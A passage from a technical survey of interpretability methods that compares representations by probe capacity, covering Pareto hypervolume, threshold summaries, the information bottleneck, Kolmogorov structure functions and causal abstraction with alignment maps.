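Neural probes often have no single natural order, since one may memorise less than another and still be more accurate. *Pareto Probing* therefore treats accuracy and complexity as two goals. Pimentel and colleagues discard any probe that is both less accurate and more complex than another. The remaining probes form the Pareto frontier, which rises from the best very simple probe to the most accurate one. Plotting several representations together shows which contribute to the overall frontier and at what complexity.

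To summarise a frontier, Pimentel and colleagues use its hypervolume. As *COM-BOM* (2025) defines it for a different problem, this is the size of the region that the frontier dominates, up to a reference point. A combination of complexity and accuracy lies in the region if some probe on the frontier is at least as simple and at least as accurate. With zero accuracy as the lower limit, and after division by the largest complexity, the hypervolume is the average over the complexity axis of the best accuracy reached so far:

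hypervolume = (1/c_max) ∫ a(c) dc, from 0 to c_max

where a(c) is the accuracy of the best probe with complexity c or less. Unlike explicitness, hypervolume rewards a representation for containing information as well as for making it easy to use. A representation that matches or beats another at every capacity can't have a smaller hypervolume.

Computing the hypervolume requires a finite maximum complexity, but a norm has no upper limit, so Pimentel and colleagues capped the nuclear norm at 400 for the simpler tasks and 700 for parsing. A higher cap gives more weight to complex probes. For instance, a representation with 60% accuracy at every complexity has a hypervolume of 0.6 under any cap. Another with 40% accuracy up to a norm of 200 and 80% beyond it has a hypervolume of 0.6 with a cap of 400 but 0.69 with a cap of 700.

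The complexity measure also affects the ranking. Pimentel and colleagues measured complexity by nuclear norm, rank and memorisation of shuffled labels. They also used a fourth test that shuffles the words too, so the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to memorise. For parts of speech in Basque, fastText vectors have a slightly larger hypervolume than BERT's under the nuclear norm, 0.86 compared with 0.85. BERT leads by 0.78 to 0.76 under rank and by 0.71 to 0.70 under the shuffled-label measure. The paper's table has no error intervals, so some of these differences may be noise.

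A single hypervolume per representation also hides which one is best at which norms. On English parts of speech, ALBERT has a larger hypervolume under the nuclear norm (0.93) than one-hot vectors (0.85), but their curves cross, so ALBERT is not better at every norm. Pimentel and colleagues reported that fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT at every norm in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but one-hot vectors have a smaller hypervolume than BERT in those languages. The claim can therefore hold only for the two together, with one-hot vectors ahead of BERT at some norms and fastText at others.

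Pimentel and colleagues warn against reporting hypervolume without the curves, because it would again reduce the analysis to a single number.

Another limitation is that the hypervolume measures accuracy from zero instead of from the no-information baseline. A lookup table that gives each Basque word its most common tag is right 86% of the time. Even random vectors, which identify words but carry no other information about them, have a hypervolume of 0.58 under the nuclear norm. Subtracting the majority guess's accuracy from the best accuracy at each complexity would lower every hypervolume on that task by the same amount. This would preserve the ranking and make the differences between representations larger relative to their scores.

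Recent studies outside probing show how the choice of reference affects hypervolume. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), on predicting when dialogues will fail, fixes the reference point at the worst possible accuracy and lateness, so hypervolumes are comparable between methods on the same task. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) compares the accuracy and size of networks and divides each hypervolume by that of the best variant. This makes the best variant easy to see, but adding a better one would lower every other variant's score.

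### The case for harder tasks

Pimentel and colleagues suspected that the tasks, as well as the metrics, were hiding the differences between representations. Researchers often ask a probe to label parts of speech, or to name the grammatical relation between two words it has been told are related. Lookup tables do fairly well on the second task too, with accuracies from 58% to 68% in the five languages. Pimentel and colleagues call such tasks "toyish" and propose dependency parsing instead, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on.

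For this they simplified a standard neural parser by removing the part that processes context. Two small networks transform each word's vector, one for its role as the head of a relation and the other for its role as the dependent. The parser then scores every pair of words and predicts the head of each word. Any information about the rest of the sentence has to come from the representation.

The table gives BERT's hypervolume minus fastText's, with complexity measured by how well a probe memorises shuffled labels.

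| Task | Basque | English | Finnish | Marathi | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | +0.01 | +0.04 | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Naming grammatical relations | +0.04 | +0.11 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Dependency parsing | +0.10 | +0.17 | +0.13 | −0.02 | +0.04 |

Parsing increases BERT's advantage in four of the five languages, by a lot in Basque, English and Finnish and only slightly in Turkish. In Marathi, fastText stays ahead. The results mostly support the claim that harder tasks reveal more of what a model's context-dependent vectors contain.

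Results on harder tasks also depend on capacity. When Pimentel and colleagues restricted the parser to simple linear probes, one-hot vectors again gave the best results. Linear probes did worse than neural ones on parsing, though they had done almost as well on parts of speech. More of the gain on the harder task therefore came at higher capacities, where the curve can distinguish representations that had looked alike.

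### The smallest sufficient capacity

A threshold summary gives an answer in units of capacity, such as "a probe needs 10 features". For a chosen share q of the attainable gain, it is

c(q) = the smallest c for which L₀ − L(c) ≥ q · (L₀ − L*)

In the first worked example, the attainable gain is 1 bit, and the probe gains 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9 bits at the four capacities. It reaches 50% of this ceiling at capacity 1 and 80% at capacity 2, but never reaches 95%. Changing the scale from logarithmic to linear relabels the threshold but doesn't change which probe it selects. The ceiling has to be the same for every representation. If each curve's ceiling were its own plateau, a representation with no information would reach the threshold with the smallest probe, which is the same fault that explicitness has.

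The result depends heavily on q. Lee and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of their linear probe for the Othello board. The probe was 85% accurate with 80 directions and 99% accurate with 120, so raising the required accuracy from 85% to 99% increases the number of directions needed by half.

Always answering "empty" is right for about 47% of squares, so 85% accuracy is only about 72% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. The numbers of directions may overestimate the capacity needed, because Lee and colleagues cut down a finished probe. A probe trained with a limit of 80 directions from the start could be more accurate.

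Mueller and colleagues used a threshold reading to estimate how many features share a concept. They limited linear probes to a fixed number of features from each sparse autoencoder. For most types of autoencoder, performance began to level off at around 10 features, close to that of a probe that read the model's full vector. For ReLU autoencoders, it had not begun to level off at 50. "Around 10" is a visual judgement about the curve, because they did not choose a share of the ceiling as the threshold in advance.

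Other considerations can override the threshold. In *H-Probes*, the probe for tree structures kept improving until it had 50 directions, but the study used 10. Removing more directions from the model disturbed its outputs more widely. So 10 is a compromise between recovering structure and keeping the edit targeted, and doesn't mean that 10 directions hold nearly all the recoverable structure.

The same kind of summary works for curves over the amount of training data. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reports that probes for high-stakes and harmful conversations are close to their plateau with 80 synthetic examples, while a probe for instructions needs several hundred.

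Noise most affects the capacity at which a curve crosses a threshold where the curve is nearly flat. Suppose the gain rises by 0.01 bits each time the probe's capacity doubles, and the measured gain is 0.03 bits too low. The measured curve then crosses the threshold three doublings late, so the reported capacity is eight times too large. An interval for this capacity is therefore more informative than a single value, and a researcher can obtain one by resampling the test examples and finding the crossing point each time.

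### When the summaries disagree

The table compares the summaries on five invented curves. The baseline loss is 1 bit and the best possible loss is 0. Hypervolume uses the gain over the baseline instead of accuracy.

| Curve | Losses at capacities 0, 1, 2, 3 | Explicitness | Hypervolume | Capacity for 50% | Capacity for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1 | 2 |
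| Half, then complete | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| Late start | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| Flat at half | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | Never |
| No information | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | Never | Never |

(That both areas for the gradual curve round to 0.57 is a coincidence.)

The "half, then complete" curve is at least as good as the flat one at every capacity, but its explicitness is only half as high. Adding information that requires a stronger probe has lowered the score, even though a weak probe can still recover everything it could before. A developer could therefore raise explicitness by deleting information that is hard to use. Hypervolume and thresholds with a common ceiling don't create this incentive.

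The flat curve and the late start have the same hypervolume, but they cross. With the simplest probe, the flat representation supplies 0.5 bits and the late start supplies none. At capacity 2 or above, the flat representation still supplies 0.5 bits, while the late start supplies the full bit. The tie also depends on where the capacity axis ends. The late start would score 0.25 if the axis ended at capacity 2, and 0.75 if it continued to capacity 6 with no change in the losses. The flat curve would score 0.50 in both cases.

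The gradual curve is behind the "half, then complete" curve at capacity 0, ahead at capacity 1 and behind again from capacity 2 onward. The gradual curve does better on explicitness, and the other does better on hypervolume and the 50% threshold. They tie on the 80% threshold, which doesn't reflect the 0.1 bits that the gradual representation never supplies.

If a researcher knows the capacity of the probe or network component that will use the representation, they can report the gain at that capacity instead of choosing a summary score. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) treats probing as measuring how much information can be extracted, and uses V-information, which is this gain for one family of predictors. If the capacity isn't known in advance, comparing two representations' curves is more useful than comparing their summary scores, because the curves show the capacity at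 which the preferred representation changes.

The same approach works for a comparison with a control. Bhardwaj and colleagues asked whether extra capacity helped their probes significantly more with true progress labels than with shuffled ones. The area under the curve across all widths could be large even if the gains at larger widths were no greater than those on the control.

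## Abstractions indexed by their own size

A sufficiency curve can also plot how much information an abstraction keeps about the target against the abstraction's size, measured in categories, dimensions or bits, with no limit on the predictor's capacity. The no-information baseline is the abstraction that puts every state into one category, because that category carries no information about the target.

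Suppose eight equally likely states, numbered 0 to 7, form four pairs: 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, 6 and 7. The target is the state's pair, which has an entropy of 2 bits. The table compares some ways to group the states.

| Grouping | Categories | Bits kept about the state | Bits kept about the pair | Best accuracy at naming the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0–3, 4–7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
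| 0–1, 2–7 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Even, odd | 2 | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| 0–3, 4–5, 6–7 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 75% |
| The four pairs | 4 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| All separate | 8 | 3 | 2 | 100% |

The best groupings with one, two, three and four categories keep 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 bits about the pair, and more categories add nothing. Three categories could hold up to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits if they were equally common. But the most even split of eight states, into groups of three, three and two, has to break up a pair and keeps at most 1.31 bits.

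Splitting the states into even and odd also uses two categories, but it keeps nothing, because each category contains one member of every pair. Of the 127 ways to sort eight states into two categories, three keep the full bit and eight keep nothing. Size alone doesn't determine how much an abstraction keeps, so the curve has to show the best abstraction of each size.

Trying every grouping of states into categories soon becomes impractical, since 8 states have 4,140 groupings and 20 states have more than 51 trillion. Splitting one category at a time is much faster but can miss the best grouping. For example, if the target is which of six equally likely states occurred, the best two categories hold three states each. Splitting one of them gives three categories that preserve 1.46 bits of information about the target, whereas three categories of two states each preserve 1.58 bits.

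### Which distinctions an abstraction keeps

In *When Does Less Information Pay?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026) listed all 15 ways to group four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. They computed the best accuracy possible with each grouping on three tasks: naming the first bit, naming the second bit, and saying whether the two bits differ (XOR). The table shows six of the groupings, with averages calculated from the three accuracies.

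| Grouping | Bits kept about the state | First bit | Second bit | XOR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 00 01 10, 11 | 0.81 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 00 01, 10 11 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| 00 10, 01, 11 | 1.5 | 75% | 100% | 75% | 83% |
| 00 01, 10, 11 | 1.5 | 100% | 75% | 75% | 83% |
| All separate | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the first-bit task, a grouping that keeps 1 bit of information about the state is always right, but one that keeps 1.5 bits is right only 75% of the time because it merges 00 with 10. In 57 of 243 comparisons between groupings that keep different amounts of information about the state, the grouping that keeps more has no more information about the correct answer.

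Discarding distinctions is never an advantage in itself. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues made 135 comparisons between a grouping and a finer version of it. The finer version had a higher best accuracy in 90 and the same best accuracy in 45. Its best accuracy can't be lower, because a predictor can give the same answer for both halves of a split category. A smaller abstraction can be more accurate than a larger one only if it keeps a distinction that the larger one lacks.

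Penalizing size can change the ranking. Suppose a perfect score is worth 1 and each bit kept about the state subtracts λ. On the first-bit task, the grouping that separates the two answers then scores 1 − λ, and the single category, which keeps no bits, scores 0.5. When λ exceeds 0.5, the single category scores higher.

### The information bottleneck curve

Counting categories ignores how common they are, and it allows only whole numbers. The information bottleneck instead measures size as the mutual information between the input X and the abstraction Z. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, introduced this approach. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), their motivation was that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant and nothing else. The information bottleneck curve gives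 the most information about the target Y that an abstraction of each size can keep:

F(r) = max I(Z;Y), over all Z with I(X;Z) ≤ r

Z may depend on X partly at random, but it depends on Y only through X. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) calls I(Z;Y) relevance and I(X;Z) complexity. According to the paper, researchers first chose mutual information for both because it was intuitive, and later connected it to data compression under log loss. An unrestricted predictor given the best abstraction of size r has a log loss of H(Y) − F(r), so F(r) is its gain over the no-information baseline.

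The curve starts at F(0) = 0, because an abstraction Z with no information about the input X has none about the target Y. By the data processing inequality, it can't rise above I(X;Y). It reaches that ceiling once Z can distinguish every pair of inputs that give the target different probabilities. In Nikolaou's digit task, the input has 19 bits, but the curve reaches its ceiling of 0.405 bits at a size of 2. It is already at least 0.390 bits at a size of 1, because an abstraction that records only which half of the range the input falls in achieves that.

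The curve is also concave, meaning that each extra bit of size adds no more relevance than the one before. Two abstractions can be mixed by tossing a coin for each input to decide which one to use, and recording the result. The mixture's size and relevance are averages of the originals', weighted by the coin's probabilities. Every point on the straight line between two attainable points is therefore attainable, so the curve can't fall below that line.

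For the eight states, the curve rises one for one until r = 2 and then stays flat at 2 bits. All the groupings in the first table lie on it except the even–odd split, which keeps nothing about the pair. The eight separate states are on the flat part, where they take 3 bits to keep 2, which is 1 bit more than necessary. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* explains this excess. If S is a summary of X that is sufficient for Y, such as the pair, then any abstraction Z computed from X has the size

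I(X;Z) = I(S;Z) + I(X;Z|S)

The last term is the detail that Z keeps within the groups of S. For the eight separate states, this is the 1 bit that distinguishes the two members of a pair. Averaging the abstraction's behaviour over the inputs in each group removes this term and leaves I(Z;Y) unchanged. Replacing X by S therefore leaves the entire curve unchanged, so a researcher who knows a sufficient summary can compute the curve from a much smaller table of probabilities. *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck* proves this only for exactly sufficient summaries.

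### When the input determines the target

Researchers usually trace the curve by putting a price on size, as in the four-state example. For a price β between 0 and 1, they look for the abstraction that maximises

I(Z;Y) − β · I(X;Z)

and then repeat the search with other prices. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that this fails when the input determines the target, as in many classification problems. On the rising part of the eight-state curve, I(Z;Y) and I(X;Z) are equal, so the score is (1 − β)r. It is highest at r = 2 for every price strictly between 0 and 1. The search therefore returns the four pairs each time and never finds the abstractions with two or three categories. At β = 1, all the points on the slope tie.

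Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a different score, which recovers the whole curve by squaring the size term. On the slope, the score is r − βr², which is highest at r = 1/(2β), so each point is optimal for a different weight β. They also show that the original score has nearly the same problem when the input almost determines the target, because the solutions for all weights cluster around the corner.

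A second difficulty is that some abstractions on the curve are of no interest. For example, a device that outputs the correct pair with probability 1/2, and a blank otherwise, has a size of 1 bit and keeps 1 bit about the pair, the same as the grouping into 0–3 and 4–7. An optimal position on the curve therefore doesn't show that an abstraction captures any structure among the states.

Kolchinsky and colleagues also use the result to conclude that, if a neural network classifies almost perfectly and each input has one correct label, its layers can differ in how much they compress the input but not in how much they keep about the label. The last layer of such a network keeps nearly all of the label's entropy, H(Y). Each earlier layer must keep at least as much as the last and at most H(Y), so all of them keep about the same amount. For these networks, the conclusion contradicts a proposal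 that layers trade prediction for compression, with early layers favouring prediction and later ones compression.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

Kolmogorov's structure function is a curve that describes a single object, such as one string of bits. It therefore doesn't need the target or the input probabilities that the later information bottleneck requires. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed it in the early 1970s, and *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* cites a talk he gave in Tallinn in 1974.

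The abstraction here is a finite set S that contains the string x. Describing x only as a member of S ignores everything that distinguishes it from the other members. The size of the abstraction is its Kolmogorov complexity K(S), the length in bits of the shortest program that lists the set. The structure function gives the number of bits still needed to pick out x, using the best set of each complexity:

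h(α) = min log₂|S|, over all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

Unlike the information bottleneck curve, this one falls as the abstraction grows, because it measures what remains undescribed. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the inequality that limits how fast it can fall. Anyone can describe x by describing S and then giving x's position in the list, so up to a constant

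K(x) ≤ K(S) + log₂|S|

The curve therefore can't fall below the line K(x) − α, called the sufficiency line. If a set is on the line, using it to describe x in two steps takes no more bits than the shortest program for x.

Take a string of 1,000 bits that has a 0 in every odd position and a coin flip in every even one. Its shortest program is about 500 bits long, since nothing can compress the coin flips. The set of all 1,000-bit strings has a very short description but leaves 1,000 bits to specify, so it lies about 500 bits above the line. This set is the no-information baseline, because it records only the string's length. The set of strings with zeros in the odd positions also has a short description but leaves only 500 bits to specify, so it lies on the line. The set that contains only this string is on the line too, with a complexity of 500 bits and nothing left to specify. But it includes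 the coin flips in the abstraction, much as keeping all eight states separate includes details that don't matter for the pair.

The simplest set on the line captures the regularity and leaves out the noise. For astronomical observations, its description would include the laws of gravity but not the measurement errors. This division comes from the string itself, whereas in the information bottleneck what counts as noise depends on the target. If the target were the coin flips, only the flips would be worth keeping.

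No program can compute K(x) for every string, so in practice the structure function can only be approximated. Code lengths from an actual compressor give only upper bounds on K(x).

### Sufficiency for a particular probe family

The information bottleneck puts no limit on the predictor that reads the representation, so even encrypting the representation leaves its position on the curve unchanged. *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by replacing both mutual information terms with V-information, the amount of information that predictors in a chosen family V can use.

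They call a representation V-sufficient if no other representation gives the family more V-information about the label. Among these, the V-minimal ones reveal as little as possible to the family about differences between inputs with the same label. To measure this, Dubois and colleagues assign arbitrary labels to the inputs within each class and ask how well probes in V can predict them, averaged over all possible assignments. The decodable information bottleneck minimises

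−I_V(Z→Y) + β · I_V(Z→arbitrary labels within each class)

The eight states show why the second term matters when training data is limited. Suppose the training set includes state 0 but not state 1. If the representation keeps all eight states separate, a probe can fit the training data perfectly and still predict anything for state 1. If the representation keeps only the pair, whatever the probe learned about state 0 also applies to state 1. Dubois and colleagues prove more generally that when the input determines the label and the representation is V-sufficient and V-minimal, every probe in V that minimises the training loss also reaches the best attainable loss on new data.

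To train an encoder this way, they attach one probe that predicts the real labels and usually three or four that predict arbitrary ones. They then update the encoder's weights to help the first probe and hinder the others.

Dubois and colleagues trained image encoders for neural-network probes of various widths, then tested them with probes of the same and different widths. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, each probe did best with an encoder trained for its own width. Results were worst when narrow probes were used with encoders trained for wide ones. Training an encoder for a higher-capacity probe can thus make its output less useful to a simpler probe.

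They then measured how well probes generalise on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Besides the average probe, they searched for one that fitted the training data but did as badly as possible on the test data. The table gives the test log loss for both.

| How they trained the encoder | Worst probe | Average probe |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Approximate information bottleneck | 1.82 | 1.76 |
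| Decodable bottleneck, smaller family than the reader's | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Decodable bottleneck, same family | 1.41 | 1.38 |
| Decodable bottleneck, larger family | 1.94 | 1.74 |

If the losses are in nats, a uniform guess among ten classes has a loss of 2.30, so even the average probe on the unregularised encoder did much worse than a predictor that sees no input. Matching the family gave the best results. In theory a larger family should work just as well, but its term is harder to estimate from a finite sample. This test was designed to suit the theory, and in ordinary classification the method did slightly worse than dropout.

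In another experiment, with 562 image networks, the V-information about arbitrary labels had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the gap between training and test accuracy. The best alternative measure, based on how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights, had a correlation of 0.39. An earlier study had reported 0.48 for a slightly different version of that measure, so the advantage Dubois and colleagues found may depend on the set-up.

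### When the target is only partly known

All these abstractions assume that the target is known before anyone discards information. If the target for the eight states might be either the pair or whether the number is even, an abstraction that serves both must distinguish all eight states. If a message specifies the target beforehand, four categories are enough for the pair and two for even or odd. Uncertainty about the target can also change which small abstraction is best. In the four-state table, the grouping that isolates 11 keeps less information about the state than the one that separates the first bit, but its average accuracy over the three tasks is higher.

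Katende (2026), in *What Must Survive?*, calculates the size needed when the state is a list of numbers and each possible task asks for weighted sums of them. Before compressing the state, the encoder learns only which of K groups the task belongs to. The exact task becomes known afterwards. The smallest number of coordinates that allows exact answers to every task is

p*(K) = min over all ways to sort the tasks into at most K groups, of the largest rank(T_C)

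Here T_C combines all the tasks in group C, and its rank is the number of independent weighted sums among them. The encoder has to keep that many numbers because any task in the group might come up. Katende requires the compression to be continuous, since otherwise the encoder could pack several numbers into the digits of one.

One example is a simulation divided into 64 regions, with 256 coordinates shared by all regions and another 128 for each region. A user will later ask about one region. If the encoder has no advance information about which one, the compressed state needs 8,448 coordinates. Three bits of advance information narrow the choice to eight regions and reduce the size to 1,280 coordinates, and six bits identify the region and reduce it to 384. The compressed state needs the 256 shared coordinates however much advance information the encoder receives.

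Some advance information reduces the size more than the rest. In another example, 128 tasks form eight families, and tasks in the same family need much of the same information. Three bits that identify the family reduce the size from 3,136 coordinates to 448. Four more bits that identify the task reduce it only to 328.

Katende also allowed small errors in a test on data from the Burgers equation, a standard model of shock waves. The tasks were 12 local averages of the solution, and the encoder learned which of two groups the task belonged to. Exact answers needed six coordinates. With an error tolerance of 0.35, a well-chosen grouping needed four, while the median for 300 random groupings was still six. Finding the best grouping is computationally hard in general, but good approximations exist if the tasks overlap only in a shared core.

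A similar test on image classifiers shows why the loss matters. The tasks were the scores for ten classes, and Katende compressed the images' representations to four coordinates, one fewer than exact scores require. The largest standardised error in a score on test images was only 0.033, but accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.6 on street-number photographs and 11.0 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. A small error can change which of two nearly equal scores is higher. The formula covers only linear tasks, and it counts coordinates, not the bits needed to store them.

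### Keeping a goal's value or the action it requires

An abstraction can also keep all the information about one target and lose information about a closely related one. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies this in systems that learn from recorded behaviour how to reach goals. In the systems it examines, a high-level policy chooses an intermediate goal and passes a compressed version of it to a low-level policy, which chooses the actions. Developers usually train this compressed goal to predict value, a measure of how quickly the system can reach the goal.

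Suppose an agent on a number line can step left or right. Its distance from the goal determines the value exactly, so a representation that keeps only the distance loses no information about value. But this representation is the same for a goal one step to the left and a goal one step to the right, although they require opposite actions. If both directions are equally likely, the representation lacks 1 bit of information about the correct action.

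Hyeon and colleagues measure the two losses separately. Write S for the current state, G for the goal, Z for its representation, A for the optimal action and V for the value (here a number, not a probe family):

action gap = I(A;G|S,Z)

value gap = I(V;G|S,Z)

Each gap is the information that the full goal would still add. The action gap is also the part of the low-level policy's excess log loss that no amount of training can remove while Z stays the same. If the value gap is zero, the action gap equals

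I(A;G|S,V) − I(A;Z|S,V)

The first term is the information the goal gives about the action once the value is known, and the second is how much of that information the representation keeps.

To compare the gaps with actual performance, Hyeon and colleagues built a 4 × 4 grid in which an agent picks up and moves two cubes, small enough to compute the optimal actions, the values and both gaps exactly. They tested many goal representations and found that success followed the action gap much more closely than the value gap. A representation that kept only the directions to the goal tended to succeed, although it discarded the distances needed for the value. One that kept only the value often failed. The strength of this pattern depends on which representations they included, and they claim only that a small value gap doesn't guarantee a small action gap.

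They then replaced the value-based representation in a larger system with one trained together with the low-level policy to predict actions. The table gives success rates on simulated robot tasks from the OGBench benchmark.

| Task | Trained to predict value | Trained to predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Scene with several objects | 56% | 78% |
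| Cubes, from camera images | 5% | 53% |
| Scene, from camera images | 23% | 53% |

The improvement was smaller on noisier recordings, from 25% to 29% with two cubes. A simpler system without intermediate goals reached 69% on the two-cube task in the table, better than either version, but only 1% with four cubes.

The value-based version also did much worse on the cube tasks when Hyeon and colleagues supplied correct intermediate goals, so poor planning doesn't explain the difference. The value estimates were reliable, since they rose as they should along successful routes. But nobody can compute the action gap exactly in these larger tasks, so the value-based representation may have lost the information about actions or kept it in a form that the low-level policy couldn't use. Training the representation and the policy together would help in either case.

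Keeping the whole goal uncompressed avoids any action gap, but its success rate was 27% with two cubes and 23% with three, compared with 42% and 41% for the representation trained on actions. Hyeon and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to irrelevant detail, which makes the intermediate goal harder for the high-level policy to predict.

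## Causal abstraction when the alignment map grows more complex

A probe can show that a network's activations hold some information, but not that the network uses it. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes accordingly, as Li and colleagues did when they edited the board state represented in the Othello network's activations. Causal abstraction extends this test to a whole algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running, locates its variables in the activations, and checks whether changing a variable there has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm.

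To locate the variables, the researcher needs a function called an alignment map. Training usually selects this map from a family of possible maps. The family can be small or large, so measuring the result at different sizes gives another curve over capacity.

### Swapping a variable between two inputs

In the hierarchical equality task, a network receives four objects. The correct answer is "yes" if the two objects match in both the left and right pairs, or in neither. One algorithm computes whether the left pair matches (L) and whether the right pair matches (R), then answers "yes" if L and R are equal.

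Suppose the base input is circle, circle, star, star. Both pairs match, so the answer is "yes". In a second input, the source, the left pair is a circle and a square, so L is "no". If we run the algorithm on the base but give L its value from the source, L and R differ and the answer becomes "no". This swap is called an interchange intervention. If the network runs the same algorithm, the same swap inside the network should also change its answer to "no".

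The swap is easy in a network described by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ stand for the left pair. Both units are 0 if the pair matches, and one is positive if it doesn't, so copying these two units from the source's run into the base's run swaps L. But someone built this network by hand. Trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons that also hold other information, so the alignment map φ first rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The map has to be invertible, and the test works like this:

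1. Run the network on the base and the source, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Apply φ to both sets of activations.
3. Replace the base's coordinates for L with the source's.
4. Apply the inverse map, φ⁻¹, and let the network continue from the resulting activations.
5. Check whether the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.

Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model agree. If each pair matches half the time, guessing scores 50% on the equality task. A map that leaves a perfect network's activations unchanged also scores 50%, because the swap changes the correct answer half the time. The curve's baseline is therefore 50%.

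Distributed alignment search, a widely used method, fixes the number of coordinates for each variable and trains the map by gradient descent while the network stays frozen. The training labels are the algorithm's answers after each swap, so a powerful map can learn the task itself, as a powerful probe can.

### When the map does the work

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that shows how this happens. It has two internal bits, the first of which is L and the second the final answer, which the circuit copies to its output. A probe can read L perfectly from the first bit, but changing that bit alone has no effect on the output.

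Another map keeps the first bit and replaces the second with whether the two bits are equal. The second bit is the answer, which records whether L equals R, so the new coordinate is R. If L and R are both 1 in the base and L is 0 in the source, the new coordinates after the swap are 0 and 1. To recover the internal bits, the inverse map keeps the 0 and sets the answer bit to 0 because 0 and 1 differ. The circuit then outputs 0, as the algorithm requires. Every other swap also works, so the accuracy is 100%, even though the inverse map calculated the answer.

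No linear map can do this. Consider two swaps that change L from 1 to 0, where the base and the source in each swap have the same answer bit. In the first swap that bit is 1, so R is 1 in the base and the answer should change to 0. In the second the bit is 0, so R is 0 in the base and the answer should change to 1. The source differs from the base by the same amount in both swaps, so a linear map changes the activations by the same amount, even though the answer has to change in opposite directions.

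Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this result. For any network and any algorithm that computes the same task, an alignment map with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy exists if five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer is input-injective, meaning that no two inputs produce the same activations there.
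- Every layer is output-surjective, meaning that for each possible answer, some activations at that layer make it the network's clear first choice.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual inputs. Input-injectivity is essentially the assumption that Pimentel and colleagues made about BERT's vectors. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights satisfies this assumption with probability 1. Output-surjectivity can fail in a language model with a large vocabulary, but they cite evidence that such models can usually produce every word in practice.

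The proof builds a lookup table. For a single variable L, it numbers the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. No two inputs share the same activations, so the map can give input n the coordinates (n, n), with the first reserved for L. Each coordinate alone identifies the input, so the first determines L.

Swapping L from input 8 into input 5 produces the coordinates (8, 5). No actual input has these coordinates, so the inverse map can send them to any activations not already in use. The two numbers identify both inputs and therefore determine the algorithm's answer after the swap. Output-surjectivity guarantees that some activations make the network give that answer. Slightly different activations give the same answer, so uncountably many would work, and some are always unused. For an algorithm with variables in several layers, the proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

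Such a map contains the right answer to every swap, and the network only has to output it. The perfect score is then no evidence about how the network solves the task. However, the theorem shows only that the map exists, not that training can find it or that a map trained on some inputs will work on others.

### Map capacity in the equality tasks

Sutter and colleagues trained maps from three families. The identity map keeps the original neurons, and a search picks which ones to swap. The linear map multiplies the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. The nonlinear map is a reversible neural network, whose capacity depends on its depth and width. Picking neurons is a special case of the linear map, but a small reversible network may be unable to express every rotation, so the families are not fully nested and a curve through them could fall as the maps grow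 more complex.

For the hierarchical equality task, they trained a network with three layers of 16 units until it was more than 99% accurate. Each object was a list of four random numbers. They fitted the maps on 1.28 million swaps and tested them on 10,000 others. The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, accuracy for the algorithm that computes L and R dropped substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the variables are easier to find earlier in the network. A nonlinear map with 10 layers was close to perfect in all three layers. Which layer appears best therefore depends on capacity, as it did with probes on the Othello network.

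They also tested networks at different stages of training, including one with its random starting weights. On that network's first layer, the most complex map reached over 80% in the best of five runs, which is at least 60% of the way from the 50% baseline to a perfect score. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because a random network doesn't solve the task. A likely explanation is that every test case involves a swap, which gives the map a chance to alter the activations and correct the answer. Simpler maps scored higher as training went on.

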